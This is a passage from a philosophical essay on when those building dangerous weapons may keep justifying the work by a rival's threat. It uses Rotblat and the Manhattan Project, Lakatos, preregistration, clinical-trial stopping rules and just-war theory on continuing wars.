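Even then, Lakatos would not say that the planet had refuted Newton's theory, because he held that no theory is refuted until a better one exists. The better theory must predict new facts, explain whatever the old one explained, and have some of its new predictions confirmed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that he thought people must keep a failing theory until such a replacement arrives, because he seems to have thought it reasonable to give up Marxism without another theory of capitalism's fate to replace it.

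His test can also mislead researchers for years. In 1974 his follower Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, judged that research attributing IQ differences between groups to environment was degenerating compared with research attributing them to heredity. Thirteen years later James Flynn reported that children and grandchildren were scoring far higher than their parents and grandparents had, which heredity could not explain. Lakatos's theory allows for such recoveries. He said that his method offered no "instant rationality", and that researchers could honestly stay with a degenerating programme and try to revive it, as long as they kept the record public.

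### The German short cut

Joseph Rotblat revised his reason for working on the bomb in this way in 1944. Slow progress at Los Alamos suggested that Germany could not be close to a bomb, but he recalled in the National Security Archive interview that he stayed in case the Germans found a short cut.

Applying the evidence from Los Alamos to Germany required the auxiliary assumption that German physicists would meet the same difficulties and need about as much time and industry to overcome them. The idea that Germany might find a short cut replaced that assumption. This was reasonable at first, because Rotblat knew a great deal about the American effort and very little about the German one, and Germans had done much of the work that led to fission. He could doubt a long inference while waiting for direct evidence and still be willing to learn.

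The repair was too vague. Rotblat did not say in the interview what the short cut might be, how long it would take or what traces it would leave, and an unspecified short cut is compatible with almost any discovery. If the Allies found no large factories, a builder could say that the short cut did not need them. If they captured a laboratory and found only small experiments, the builder could say that the real work was somewhere else, and if captured scientists said they had given up, that they were lying. A builder who reasons this way is like Lakatos's physicist with his planet, cloud and magnetic field, except that the builder asks for money to continue the project rather than to test the latest idea.

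A progressive repair would have specified the short cut. Suppose a physicist had proposed in early 1944 that Germany would make plutonium in a heavy-water reactor to avoid building the vast plants needed to separate uranium. The Allies could then have looked for tonnes of heavy water going to one site, a reactor with a supply of cooling water, and a chemical works for extracting plutonium from the reactor's used uranium. Nobody who thought Germany had given up would have expected to find these. If agents had found the chemical works, the case for the Manhattan Project would have been stronger. If they had found that Germany had too little heavy water for such a reactor, the physicist would have had to withdraw the proposal.

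The word "may" also makes the builder's claim hard to disprove. Lakatos points out that no finite set of observations can disprove a general claim about probabilities, and a rival that fails to build a bomb may still have had a good chance of building one. But the justification can fail even if the claim is not disproved. In the worked example, the work was justified only if the rival's unaided chance of succeeding first was above 16%, so evidence that brings the estimated chance below 16% would void the justification.

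That example began with a 40% chance that the rival would succeed. Suppose that 30 of those 40 points belong to the ordinary route, which needs a large plant, and 10 to a short cut that would leave no trace. Suppose also that a search would find an existing plant nine times in ten, and that a rival that is going to fail has no plant. If the search finds nothing, the ordinary route falls from 30 points to 3, while the short cut stays at 10 and failure stays at 60. The total is now 73 points, of which 13 represent success, so the chance that the rival succeeds is about 18% and the work is still barely justified. If the short cut had accounted for only 5 of the original 40 points, the chance would have fallen to about 12% and the work would no longer be justified.

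So a builder may reasonably take a short cut more seriously after an unsuccessful search. In the first version, the short cut's chance rises from 10% to about 14%. But the builder is not entitled to shift all the probability that the ordinary route has lost to the short cut and keep claiming 40%. That would make the claim irrefutable, because no search could lower the figure.

Rotblat did not do this. When Chadwick told him that Germany had abandoned its project, he believed it and left. The New York Review of Books suggests that the news came from Alsos, an American intelligence mission that found evidence in Strasbourg that Germany had no large-scale bomb project. The dates do not quite fit, because Allied troops reached Strasbourg only in late November 1944, about a month after Chadwick's news. Whatever its source, Rotblat could have dismissed the report as incomplete or as a German deception.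 He instead accepted that it refuted his fear, although he had never said what would.

People can rely on a testable claim without testing it. Evidence that Germany would not get a bomb might have reached Rotblat sooner. According to the Federation of American Scientists, British atomic scientists learned this in the summer of 1943 but seem to have made no intense effort to alert their American colleagues. Not every British project scientist can have known, since Rotblat worked at Liverpool until early 1944 and was still worried. But if some of them did know, he kept relying on the German threat for months partly because nobody told him.

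Another possible repair is to change the rival. Japan would have been a poor substitute for Germany because, as the CERN Courier notes, it was common knowledge that Japan lacked the resources to make a bomb. The scientists who stayed on because of Japan were therefore not replacing one rival bomb-maker with another. The magazine also describes how fear of a post-war arms race was replacing the fear of Germany. This new fear concerned no particular country, so capturing a laboratory could not have ended it. It was at least as good a reason to stop building bombs as to continue.

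### Why a builder deserves less patience than a physicist

Keeping a scientific theory too long usually does little harm. Astronomers waited nearly three centuries to see the shift in the stars that Copernicus's theory predicted, and the wait endangered nobody. People can be harmed when a state enforces its scientific opinions, as the Soviet Union did when it persecuted geneticists, but then the harm comes from the persecution. Even Popper saw some value in dogmatism, and Lakatos quotes his remark that scientists who gave up a theory too readily would never discover its strength.

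A builder that keeps its claim too long exposes other people to accidents, misuse and whatever the rival does in response. The builder also needs the claim to last only until the work is finished. Rotblat's short cut lasted for most of 1944, a short time for a theory but a large part of the Manhattan Project. If builders had the decades that Lakatos allows a young research programme, few would have to stop before finishing.

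Giving up too early is also dangerous. Scientists who abandon a theory by mistake can return to it, but the Allies might have had no second chance if Germany had found a short cut. The high stakes therefore do not show that a builder should stop at the first contrary report, but they make it more urgent to test each repair and hard to excuse one that nobody can test.

Lakatos's demand that scientists keep a theory until they have a better one suits builders even less. A physicist who gives up Newton's theory with nothing to replace it can no longer calculate the paths of the planets, so it makes some sense to wait for a replacement. A builder that loses its reason to believe in the threat doesn't need another account of what the rival is doing, because the standing objection to dangerous work applies again at once.

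Most builders also cannot meet Lakatos's condition for persistence, which is that the record be public. Outsiders could not count the Manhattan Project's failed predictions the way they can count a physicist's. Secrecy may be unavoidable in such work, but it prevents builders from defending their persistence by citing the freedom scientists have.

A builder who finds no sign of a rival project can say that the rival has hidden it. This is more plausible than an astronomer's claim that a cloud of dust hides a missing planet, because rivals do hide their laboratories. It is also more tempting, because a well-hidden project and no project at all can look exactly alike. The builder therefore needs independent evidence of concealment, such as false shipping records or specialists who have disappeared from their universities.

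Finally, a rival-threat justification contains value judgements, which no observation can refute. Captured documents can show that the rival plans to conquer its neighbours, but not how many deaths from accidents would be acceptable to prevent the conquest, or whether harm that the builder causes counts for more than harm that it fails to prevent. Popper meant his criterion of falsifiability to separate empirical science from everything else, so being unfalsifiable does not count against a moral judgement.

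People can still criticise such value judgements by argument, for instance by asking whether the builder would accept the same trade if its own citizens bore the risk. But some of these judgements make almost every fact about the rival irrelevant. A builder might hold that even the smallest chance of a rival victory justifies any hazard to anyone. It could then truthfully say that no discovery about the rival's prospects would make it stop, short of certainty that the rival would fail, so an opponent would have to dispute the judgement itself.

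## Whether it matters that conditions are stated beforehand

Suppose that in Liverpool in 1939 Rotblat had written himself a note promising to stop work on the bomb if intelligence showed that Germany was not building one. Chadwick's news in October 1944 would have given him the same reason to leave with or without the note, because the note could not have changed the strength of the evidence about Germany. Likewise, in the worked example, a search that finds no plant lowers the rival's chance from 40% to about 18%, whether or not the builder had announced that the search would count. If the evidence has the same force either way, it is hard to see what anyone gains from an advance statement.

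### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers of science have argued about a version of this question since the nineteenth century. *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* (Dellsén, 2025) defines a hypothesis as accommodating data if somebody designed it to fit them, and as predicting data if it fits them without such design. William Whewell thought successful predictions counted more in a theory's favor, because he did not believe a false theory could predict something surprising by luck. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress "the ignorant vulgar" and found it strange that scientific thinkers gave them so much weight.

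John Maynard Keynes took Mill's side in 1921. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) quotes him calling the peculiar virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought that people who propose a hypothesis before they have the data usually have some other ground for it, and that this ground makes the hypothesis stronger, so a mere guess gains nothing from being proposed early.

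An example by the philosopher Patrick Maher makes Keynes's view harder to accept. One person watches 99 tosses of a coin, writes down the apparently random results, and adds that the hundredth toss will be heads. Another person writes down the same hundred results before the first toss and gets the first 99 right. The lists and the tosses are the same in both cases, but most people would trust the second person more about the hundredth toss. Maher argues that this is because the second person probably has a reliable method. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹. Even if only one person in a trillion could foresee coin tosses, someone who got 99 right would almost certainly have that ability. The first person's list is no evidence of it, because anyone can copy down results.

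Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 tosses alternate perfectly between tails and heads. Both people now say that the pattern will continue, and there is little reason to trust one more than the other, since anybody can see the pattern. This suggests that the order of events mattered in Maher's version only because it revealed something observers could not see for themselves.

Many philosophers now accept some form of weak predictivism, the view that successful prediction is a sign of some other good feature of a hypothesis, though they disagree about which feature. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, proposed that prediction is a sign that nobody has fitted the hypothesis too closely to the data. Suppose a chemist measures how much salt dissolves at ten temperatures, and the true relation is a straight line. Each measurement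 is slightly wrong, so the line misses most of the points. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass through all of them, but only by bending to follow the errors, so it will probably predict an eleventh measurement badly. If the chemist chose the curve before taking the measurements, it cannot have been fitted to their errors.

On this view, accommodation (fitting a theory to data already in hand) is defective only when the method fails to guard against overfitting. A chemist who uses complicated curves only when there is strong evidence for them can fit a line to old measurements without harm. Whether the theory or the data came first then matters little to anyone who can inspect the method, but people who can't inspect it may have to judge by which came first.

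The order of events is only a rough guide to how someone built a theory. Physicists already knew about the drift in Mercury's orbit, but many people say general relativity predicted it because Einstein seems not to have used the drift in constructing the theory. Similarly, a builder could draft fair conditions after receiving the first reports about its rival, provided it ignored them. But outsiders could check the date of the conditions much more easily than they could establish what the builder had ignored.

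### What the order of events shows about a builder

Stating the conditions in advance can be indirect evidence about the builder, even though it adds nothing to the evidence about the rival. A builder that decides what would void its justification only after reading the latest report on the rival may choose a standard that the report doesn't meet. If the builder set the standard first, it cannot have fitted it to the report.

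When a builder that has stated no conditions announces that it is continuing, outsiders who cannot see its intelligence can have reason to trust it less. Suppose they think it equally likely that the builder judges evidence fairly and that it will find a reason to continue whatever happens. Suppose also that there is an even chance of evidence that ought to end the work. A fair builder would continue half the time and a biased one always, so after the announcement outsiders should lower their estimate of the probability that the builder is fair from one half to one third. They should do this even if the builder is in fact fair and has good grounds for continuing, because they cannot tell that it is.

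Now suppose the builder had named an adequate condition that outsiders can check. Fair and biased builders alike would continue until the condition was met, so continuing before then gives outsiders no reason to lower their estimate of the builder's fairness. Only a biased builder would continue afterward. The statement therefore protects a fair builder from undeserved suspicion as well as exposing a biased one.

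The calculation assumes that a biased builder would name an adequate condition, but such a builder would do better to name one that will never be met. The MAUD Committee wrote down its exception for "complete disarmament" well before there was a bomb, and nobody could have learned anything about the committee's fairness by waiting for disarmament. Stating the condition early prevents the builder from fitting it to later evidence, but does not make it a good test of the builder's fairness.

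A further objection to asking what a biased builder would do is that builders who adjust their reasons may not know they are doing so. Peter Lipton made a similar point about scientists, who may think it natural to alter a theory to fit an awkward result when their colleagues can see that the change is forced. If people could always recognise their own fudging, they could correct it without a rule about timing. The idea of a German short cut may have seemed natural to Rotblat in 1944, and at first it was natural.

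Dellsén argues that prediction also has a disadvantage, because a scientist who has publicly predicted a result has a motive to manipulate or fabricate data to confirm it. A scientist who designs a hypothesis to fit existing data has no such motive, so learning that a hypothesis accommodates its data can be a reason to trust the data. Dellsén does not think this refutes weak predictivism, since a hypothesis can gain in one way from prediction and in another from accommodation.

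This objection is more serious for builders than for most scientists, because a state that builds a weapon usually controls the agency that reports on its rival. Suppose the state promises to stop if the agency concludes that the rival has closed its laboratory. Officials who want the work to continue can no longer easily change the condition, so they have a reason to pressure the agency instead. Stating conditions in advance is therefore of limited use unless someone independent can examine the evidence.

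### Evidence from hiring, medicine and psychology

In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen had participants judge male and female applicants for jobs that people associate with one sex, such as chief of police. Participants favoured applicants of that sex by deciding that the job required whatever qualifications those applicants happened to have, not by thinking them better qualified. When participants committed to criteria before learning the applicant's sex, the discrimination disappeared.

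The experiments are good evidence that people can adjust their standards to reach a conclusion they favour, and that committing to criteria early can prevent this. But the participants who committed early did not know whom their criteria would help. A builder always knows that a strict condition may stop its work and a lenient one will not. It lacks only the future evidence, so early commitment protects it less from its own preferences.

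In a larger test from medicine, *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards.

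None of the researchers in the earlier group had registered their trials before publication, while all in the later group had. Registration required them to declare their main outcome in advance. Previously, researchers who measured ten outcomes could present the most favourable one as the main result. If a treatment does nothing and the ten measures are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show a significant difference at the usual 5% level.

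Registration coincided exactly with the change of period, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000. Ordinary care for heart patients had been improving, so new treatments had less to add. The institute was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas independent investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin thought some rival explanations unlikely. For example, about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods, so tougher comparisons do not explain the decline. But with so few trials and so many possible causes, they declined to say that registration was responsible.

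Comparing outcomes within the later group avoids the problem of dates. Twelve of the 25 trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, nearly half could have reported a success. Some of those benefits may have been real, and the figure doesn't estimate how many researchers would have made that choice.

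Psychologists have gone further with a format called the registered report, in which reviewers assess the plan and the journal decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. Scheel and colleagues (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. They looked at the first hypothesis in each. The results supported it in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

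That large difference has several possible causes. Journals have long preferred positive results, so many failed tests never became ordinary papers. Researchers may also choose registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt, which would lead to more failures. Scheel and colleagues thought it plausible that the format reduces selective publication, false positives, or both, but their comparison cannot show how much each contributes.

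Studies have found mixed evidence on whether preregistration lowers the share of positive results when researchers only file a dated plan, without prior review. Much of the benefit of registered reports may come from the reviewers and the journal's promise to publish whatever the result, both of which are missing when a builder records its conditions privately.

### Departing from the plan

Willroth and Atherton (2024) write in *Best Laid Plans* that psychologists rarely follow a preregistered plan perfectly, and that most departures are unreported or reported unsystematically. After surveying 34 journal editors, they offered a standard template for reporting departures, arguing that a plan can still be useful if readers know where the researchers departed from it.

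Some departures from a preregistered plan improve the research. Lakens's *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (2024) lists five reasons for departing: unforeseen events, errors in the plan, missing information, violations of untested assumptions, and the discovery that an auxiliary assumption is false. A departure can make the test of a hypothesis more or less severe, and it can also make the conclusion more valid.

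Suppose, for example, that early in 1941 the British had promised to stop work on the bomb if Germany lost interest in heavy water. The promise would have depended on the auxiliary assumption that Germany needed heavy water to build a bomb. Once the MAUD Committee dropped that assumption, keeping the promise would have been foolish, because Germany could have given up heavy water and still built a bomb by the committee's own method.

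But a builder that merely wants to carry on can say much the same thing. Once its condition is met, it can nearly always find an assumption behind the condition to question. Outsiders would need to know whether it would have questioned the same assumption if the evidence had gone the other way. A builder that finds faults in its conditions only when they require it to stop is choosing its standards after the fact, even if each fault is real.

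In *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026), the philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that the purpose of stating hypotheses beforehand is to test them severely. A hypothesis has passed a severe test if it would very probably have failed had it been false. Researchers who dredge data for a striking pattern usually fail to give it such a test, but people can sometimes test a hypothesis severely with the same evidence that suggested it. If the police search a complete DNA database and find one match, and the test is very unlikely to match the wrong person, they have good evidence against that person even though they named no suspect beforehand. Mayo was first convinced of this by a dent in her 1976 Camaro, which she traced to a type of car by looking for a tail fin of exactly the right shape.

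A builder can properly accept that something missing from its advance statement has voided its justification, such as the discovery that its main informant invented his reports. If a builder wants to continue but gives an unlisted reason for stopping, it probably did not invent that reason to suit itself. An unlisted reason for continuing deserves more suspicion, so an advance statement is most useful for judging a builder that carries on.

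### When to stop a clinical trial

Doctors who run clinical trials must also decide in advance when to stop something that may be harming people. Results arrive gradually, and it would be wrong to keep giving patients a plainly dangerous drug just to complete the study, or to keep withholding from other patients one that plainly works. But early results are unreliable, and each additional check is another chance for error. If researchers test the results at the 5% level five times at even intervals and stop at the first significant difference, a drug with no effect has about a 14% chance of appearing to help or harm.

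Researchers therefore set stopping limits before they see any interim results. Under a common scheme devised by Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming, a trial with five checks stops at the first only if the difference between the groups is at least about 4.6 times its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance. The limit falls at each check and reaches about 2.0 at the last. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%.

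In many large trials, a monitoring board examines the interim results. It is usually made up of doctors and statisticians with no stake in the outcome. The researchers and the sponsor normally do not see how the groups compare, so they cannot change the trial to suit the results. The board recommends whether to continue, and it treats the stopping limits as guidance. It may recommend stopping before the results reach a limit if patients suffer an unforeseen side effect. It may also recommend continuing after the results cross a limit, for instance because many patients' results are still missing or a similar trial has found the opposite.

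One of the trials in Kaplan and Irvin's sample, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, shows why such monitoring matters. It tested drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats in people who had survived a heart attack. Doctors had hoped that fewer irregular beats would mean fewer deaths. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but more patients died on two of them than on a placebo, so the investigators stopped giving those two in 1989, before the trial was due to end.

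Stopping a trial early has drawbacks too. The PREVENT trial, which tested a treatment for recurrent blood clots in the veins, ended early because the treatment worked. Kaplan and Irvin note that it might also have shown a reduction in deaths if it had run to completion.

Statisticians still disagree about how the limits affect the evidence. Those who accept the likelihood principle hold that a given set of results provides the same evidence whatever the researchers' plan for stopping. Ward Edwards and two colleagues wrote in 1963 that the results mean exactly what they would have meant if the researchers had always intended to collect that number of observations. Mayo disagrees, because researchers who can stop whenever they like are more likely to reach a false conclusion, and she thinks this affects how good their evidence is. Keynes would presumably have agreed with Edwards.

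The dispute matters less to researchers who are still planning a trial. Richard Royall rejected Mayo's way of interpreting results, but he agreed that the probability of misleading evidence is relevant when researchers design a study, and thought it became irrelevant only afterwards. One can therefore favour setting limits on a trial, or conditions on a builder's justification, in advance without believing that they change what the results mean.

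### A single decision under secrecy

The figures for trials depend on repetition. A statistician can say that five checks raise the chance of a false alarm to 14% because they have a definite model of how the results vary by chance. Nobody has such a model of German physics in 1944, and there is no large sample of similar bomb projects to build one from. A builder therefore cannot use the 5% level or the O'Brien-Fleming limits without false precision.

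Mayo denies that severity is only about long-run performance. She objects that researchers who dredge their data have done a poor job, in the case at hand, of distinguishing a real effect from a chance one. The same objection applies to a builder that decides only once. If it would have found a reason to continue whatever its agents reported, it has not tested its justification.

A long project usually involves more than one decision. Suppose the rival has given up, but each monthly review of intelligence has an independent 20% chance of producing an alarming report that seems to revive the threat. Over six months, the chance of at least one such report is about 74%. A builder that keeps reviewing until it finds one, and then treats the matter as settled, will probably be able to continue. Setting a threshold before the first review would at least fix how alarming a report must be to justify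 continuing.

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle. If nobody outside the project has seen the conditions, the builder can write them after the event and claim to have held them all along. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, discuss a scientist who presents results she already has as a prediction. They quote Michael Gardner's view that lying about this is "akin to fabricating experimental results". A scientist's colleagues might remember the dates and expose the lie, but colleagues on a secret weapons project may be forbidden to speak, as Rotblat was.

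But monitoring boards also work in secret, because they must keep the results they see from patients, the public and the researchers. The important thing is that someone independent holds the plan and sees the evidence. The Manhattan Project could in principle have given a few trusted outsiders a dated list of conditions and access to the intelligence on Germany. This would not have satisfied everyone the bomb endangered, but it would have been far better than relying on what Chadwick happened to tell Rotblat.

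A drug's effect does not depend on the trial's stopping limits, but a rival that learns the builder's conditions can pretend to meet them. Even a good board may therefore need to keep the conditions secret from the rival, so neither the rival nor most of the public could use them to judge the builder. The case for stating conditions beforehand is strongest when independent people can see both the conditions and the evidence but cannot see how the builder reasons. If nobody outside the project can see the conditions or the evidence, an early statement may still help an honest builder notice that it is changing its standards, but it gives everyone else almost no reason to trust the builder.

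## What the ethics of war asks once fighting has begun

A government at war, like a builder, does things that would normally be wrong because it believes something worse would happen otherwise. Philosophers have argued for centuries about when a government may start a war, but until about 2008 they wrote much less about when it must stop.

The older argument belongs to just-war theory, which holds that some wars are right but only under strict conditions. Theorists disagree about the full list, but most versions include four tests. The war must have a just cause, usually a grave wrong to prevent or put right. It must also be likely to succeed, be proportionate, meaning that the good it does is worth the death and destruction, and be a last resort. A rival-threat justification makes similar claims about the rival, the work and the alternatives.

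Those tests are usually applied to the decision to begin. For a government or builder that has already begun, the continuation test is whether the activity is justified from now on, which is separate from whether it was right to begin.

### Why the answer can change

Moellendorf (2008), in *Jus ex Bello*, argued that a war may have to end before victory even if it was right to begin, and that it may be right to continue a war that was wrong to begin. The first can happen because even a likely success is uncertain, and an army can lose a battle it had every reason to expect to win. A government can also go to war on incomplete intelligence, through no fault of its own, and learn the enemy's real strength only by fighting. Rotblat likewise learned about Germany's prospects only by working at Los Alamos.

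Moellendorf's example of the opposite change is the Iraq war, which was still going on when he wrote. Suppose the United States had no just cause for invading in 2003, because neither Iraq's possible weapons of mass destruction nor the wish for a democratic Iraq was enough. If it had withdrawn several years later, the Iraqi state might have collapsed, and unrestrained civil war, ethnic cleansing or a regional war might have followed. If this was likely enough, preventing it could be a just cause for staying, though it had not been a reason to invade. Moellendorf did not claim that the war met this condition. He also denied that a later justification would excuse the invasion, because part of the case for staying was that leaving would compound the original wrong.

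Moellendorf proposed four tests for continuing a war. The just cause may be an original wrong that persists, a new wrong that arose during the war, or a wrong that would probably follow if one side pulled out. Whenever the cause changes, the government has to judge proportionality and likelihood of success again, because both depend on what the war is for. Last resort needs replacing, since a government already at war cannot go back and try diplomacy first. It may continue only if no diplomatic remedy is available, and it must try to create one rather than wait for an offer. He criticised President George W. Bush for rejecting, without trying it, the Iraq Study Group's advice to involve other powers in the region.

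He also warned about causes that rest on forecasts. Before a war, the just cause is usually something that has happened, such as an invasion. A government that continues a war to prevent a future catastrophe must predict what would follow its withdrawal, which adds uncertainty and should lower its confidence that the war is just. In a poll of Iraqis in the summer of 2007, 65 to 70% said that the recent increase in American troops had worsened security, and 47% wanted the Americans to leave immediately. This suggested that the troops might be helping to cause the instability that supposedly required them to stay.

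"If we stop now, the rival will win" is a forecast of the same kind, and the builder's own work may likewise have increased the danger. Moellendorf distinguishes two ways such a forecast can fail. The catastrophe might not follow a withdrawal, or it might follow whatever the army does. A builder's critics could similarly argue that the rival would slow down if the builder did, or that the rival will succeed anyway. Either argument would defeat the case for continuing, but a critic who makes both at once should explain how they fit together.

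A government that fails the tests must stop fighting, but it can still withdraw unjustly. It has to limit casualties and avoid damaging vital infrastructure and the institutions that keep order. If it still has a just cause but cannot achieve it, it must also do what it can about the wrong it is leaving behind. Moellendorf suggested that in Iraq this might have meant considering a partition, or protecting the relatively stable Kurdish region from a civil war elsewhere.

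### Whether a just cause settles the matter

In *Just Cause and the Continuous Application of Jus ad Bellum*, Steinhoff considers separate principles for ending wars superfluous, because he thinks the tests for starting a war apply throughout it. He compares this to self-defence. If a man tries to slit someone's throat, the victim may beat him to stop the attack but may not go on once he is unconscious. The ordinary law of self-defence already covers this, so no special law of ending self-defence is needed. Steinhoff also makes proportionality part of having a just cause, so a war can lose its just cause by becoming too harmful, even if the enemy is still doing wrong.

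The philosopher Jeff McMahan likewise treats just cause as a condition of continuing a war as well as starting one. On his view, an army that has achieved its just cause must stop unless it has acquired another, such as protecting people in territory it justly occupies. All three accept that whether a war is justified can change during the fighting, so the disagreement with Moellendorf is mainly over whether this calls for a new set of principles.

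In *War Exit*, Fabre (2014) argues that a government cannot decide when to stop fighting only by knowing whether its aim is just. Suppose a country is fighting to expel an invader from all its territory and discovers that it can recover only 90%. It may still continue if recovering that 90% would have been a good enough reason to go to war in the first place. If it could recover only a small part, it should normally stop. It should also normally stop short of full justice if its people would keep their basic rights and the enemy would lay down its arms for good, even if that means giving up some territory.

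Her question about partial success applies well to builders. A builder that has fallen behind might still produce a weapon soon after the rival does. Coming second achieves nothing if the aim was to stop the rival from ever having the weapon, but it could still help if the aim was to deter the rival, as Rotblat's was. In that case, the builder should ask whether the smaller benefit would have justified beginning.

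Fabre also limits which losses a government may count as reasons to keep fighting. Preserving prestige, bargaining power, or the jobs and incomes that a war provides does not normally justify killing more people. She notes, though, that some civil wars drag on because so many people live off them. The scientists who stayed at Los Alamos for their careers had the same kind of reason for continuing.

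### Harm that nobody can undo

In the worked example, continuing is easier to justify than beginning. Building added 10 units of harm and cut the rival's chance of success, *p*, by 62.5%, so beginning was justified only if *p* was above 16%. Suppose 6 of the 10 units have already happened, perhaps because an explosion killed workers and poisoned a river. Finishing will add only the other 4 units but will still bring the whole benefit. Continuing is therefore justified when 0.625 × *p* × 100 is more than 4, so the threshold falls from 16% to 6.4%.

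If the builder now learns that the rival's chance is only 10%, it should still finish the project, even though it should not have begun it. Finishing prevents 6.25 units of harm and adds 4. This leaves the project as a whole with a net loss of 3.75 units, while stopping leaves a loss of 6. Moellendorf (2015), in *Ending Wars*, accepts as ordinary prudence that it makes sense to finish a project if its benefit minus all its costs, past and future, is better than bearing the costs so far for nothing.

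A builder must not confuse the remaining harm with the remaining work. It may have spent 60% of its money while causing hardly any of the harm, because a bomb or a virus is most dangerous once it exists. If only 1 of the 10 units of harm has occurred, the threshold falls only slightly, from 16% to 14.4%.

What the work has already achieved also matters, because once most of the benefit is secured, looking only at the future may not favour carrying on. In the working draft *Endings and Aftermath in the Ethics of War*, Lazar (2010) imagines a state that would be justified in losing 1,000 lives to regain its stolen territory. It regains 99% without losing anyone, but would lose the full 1,000 lives regaining the last 1%. It should presumably settle for what it has. Similarly, suppose the builder could stop now and keep four-fifths of the benefit, because the rival has already abandoned its most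 promising approach. Finishing would remove only another 12.5% of the rival's original chance, and with 4 units of harm still to come, the threshold would rise to 32%.

### Whether the dead still count

Philosophers of war disagree sharply about whether a government deciding whether to continue a war should count the deaths so far. In *Ending War*, Rodin (2011) imagines a war whose aims justify at most 1,000 deaths. After 500 deaths and little progress, the commanders estimate that victory will take another 700. Those 700 alone are well below the limit, but they would bring the total to 1,200, so the commanders know that even a successful war will be disproportionate.

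McMahan thinks only future deaths count. In his example, as Steinhoff reports it, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Assume that saving the five justifies causing two innocent deaths but not three. The bystander pulls the switch, which malfunctions and kills two other people without diverting the trolley. He repairs it and can still save the five, but diverting the trolley will still kill the one person on the other track. If the two earlier deaths count, he must now let the five die, although nothing he does can help the two.

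Steinhoff agrees with McMahan and adds a case on the scale of a war. Suppose an army may unintentionally kill up to 1,000 civilians in stopping the murder of a million people. It has already killed 970, and finishing would kill 31 more. Under a fixed budget, it would have to stop and let the million die. A limit of 1,000 seems far too low for saving a million people, so readers who reject this result may be objecting to the number rather than to the fixed budget. But any fixed limit will produce a similar case once the deaths approach it.

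Fabre objects that if past deaths drop out, a limit on killing hardly limits anything, because a government can exceed it again and again as long as it can say each time that winning will take fewer further deaths than the limit allows. The people whose deaths would have broken the limit were protected when the war began, and they lose this protection just because the war has gone badly. Moellendorf similarly points out that the bystander's switch could keep malfunctioning, so in principle no number of deaths would require the bystander to stop. He also finds it hard to believe that critics of the war in Afghanistan were misusing the idea of proportionality when they complained of the war's total cost, as this view implies.

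A builder could abuse the 6.4% threshold in this way. With the rival at 10%, it may continue if it expects to cause 4 more units of harm. If it causes those 4 units and then expects finishing the work to cause another 4, it may continue again by the same calculation. By repeating this, it could eventually cause 100 units of harm to prevent 6.25.

But a builder that kept doing this would be reasoning badly even if past harm did not count, because its past mistakes are evidence about its present estimate. If it has caused twice as much harm as it predicted, it should treat its new estimate of 4 units as about 8. The threshold is then 12.8%, so a builder facing a 10% rival threat has to stop. Rodin similarly proposes that in war a revised estimate should require much stronger evidence than the original, because the people making it have already been wrong and because professional soldiers tend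 to believe that one more push will succeed.

This answers much of the objection without counting the dead twice. Part of the objection remains, because a builder might be unlucky rather than careless, and its forecasts would then deserve no less trust than before. In that case the 6.4% threshold seems sound, because stopping would leave people in more danger without helping anyone already harmed.

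Builders can still gain by hurrying, which is uncomfortable. Two builders might both expect an intelligence report next month. One waits, learns that the rival's chance is 10%, and is not permitted to begin. The other starts at once, causes 6 units of harm before the report arrives, and is then permitted to continue. If the second builder cared only about getting permission, it gained by starting early.

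The best response separates what the builder should do next from what it owes for having begun. The hasty builder should finish, but it did wrong by not waiting, and it can owe compensation or deserve punishment for that. It could also have arranged the work so that the most harmful steps came last. A builder that has caused only 1 unit of harm when the report arrives must stop at 10%, because that is below its threshold, which is still 14.4%.

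Rodin thinks that before a war begins, its aims must justify the expected harm from fighting plus the expected harm from possible defeat. Once a war starts, avoiding defeat becomes an aim in itself, so governments tend to fight on longer than the original cause would justify. A builder could likewise allow for the chance of abandoning the work halfway. Suppose the rival's chance is 20%, so that finishing would prevent 12.5 units of harm and cause 10. If there is a one-in-three chance that the builder will have to give up after causing 6 units, the expected benefit falls to about 8.3 units and the expected harm to about 8.7. The work should then not begin, even though it seemed justified before counting the chance of giving up.

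### Threats that the builder made worse

So far the rival's chance has not depended on the builder. Suppose instead that the rival had a 15% chance, too low to justify beginning, but the builder began anyway and frightened the rival into an effort that raised its chance to 35%, and that the rival will not slow down if the builder stops. The expected harm would have been 15 units if the builder had never begun. It is now 41 units if the builder stops, counting the 6 already done, and about 23 if it finishes. The builder should finish, but only because of a danger it created.

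Rodin compares governments in this position to a squatter who knocks over a candle and sets fire to the house he is illegally occupying. Normally he ought to leave at once, but now he must stay and put out the fire. Because he started it, he may even have a stronger duty to stay than an innocent guest would. His occupation is still unlawful. Rodin thought the United States and its allies were in roughly this position just after invading Iraq and Afghanistan.

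But the squatter may not count every inconvenience of leaving as a reason to stay. If he has redirected his mail to the house, the risk of missing an important letter doesn't count. Likewise, a builder that was wrong to start may count the danger that stopping would pose to other people, but not the damage to its own reputation.

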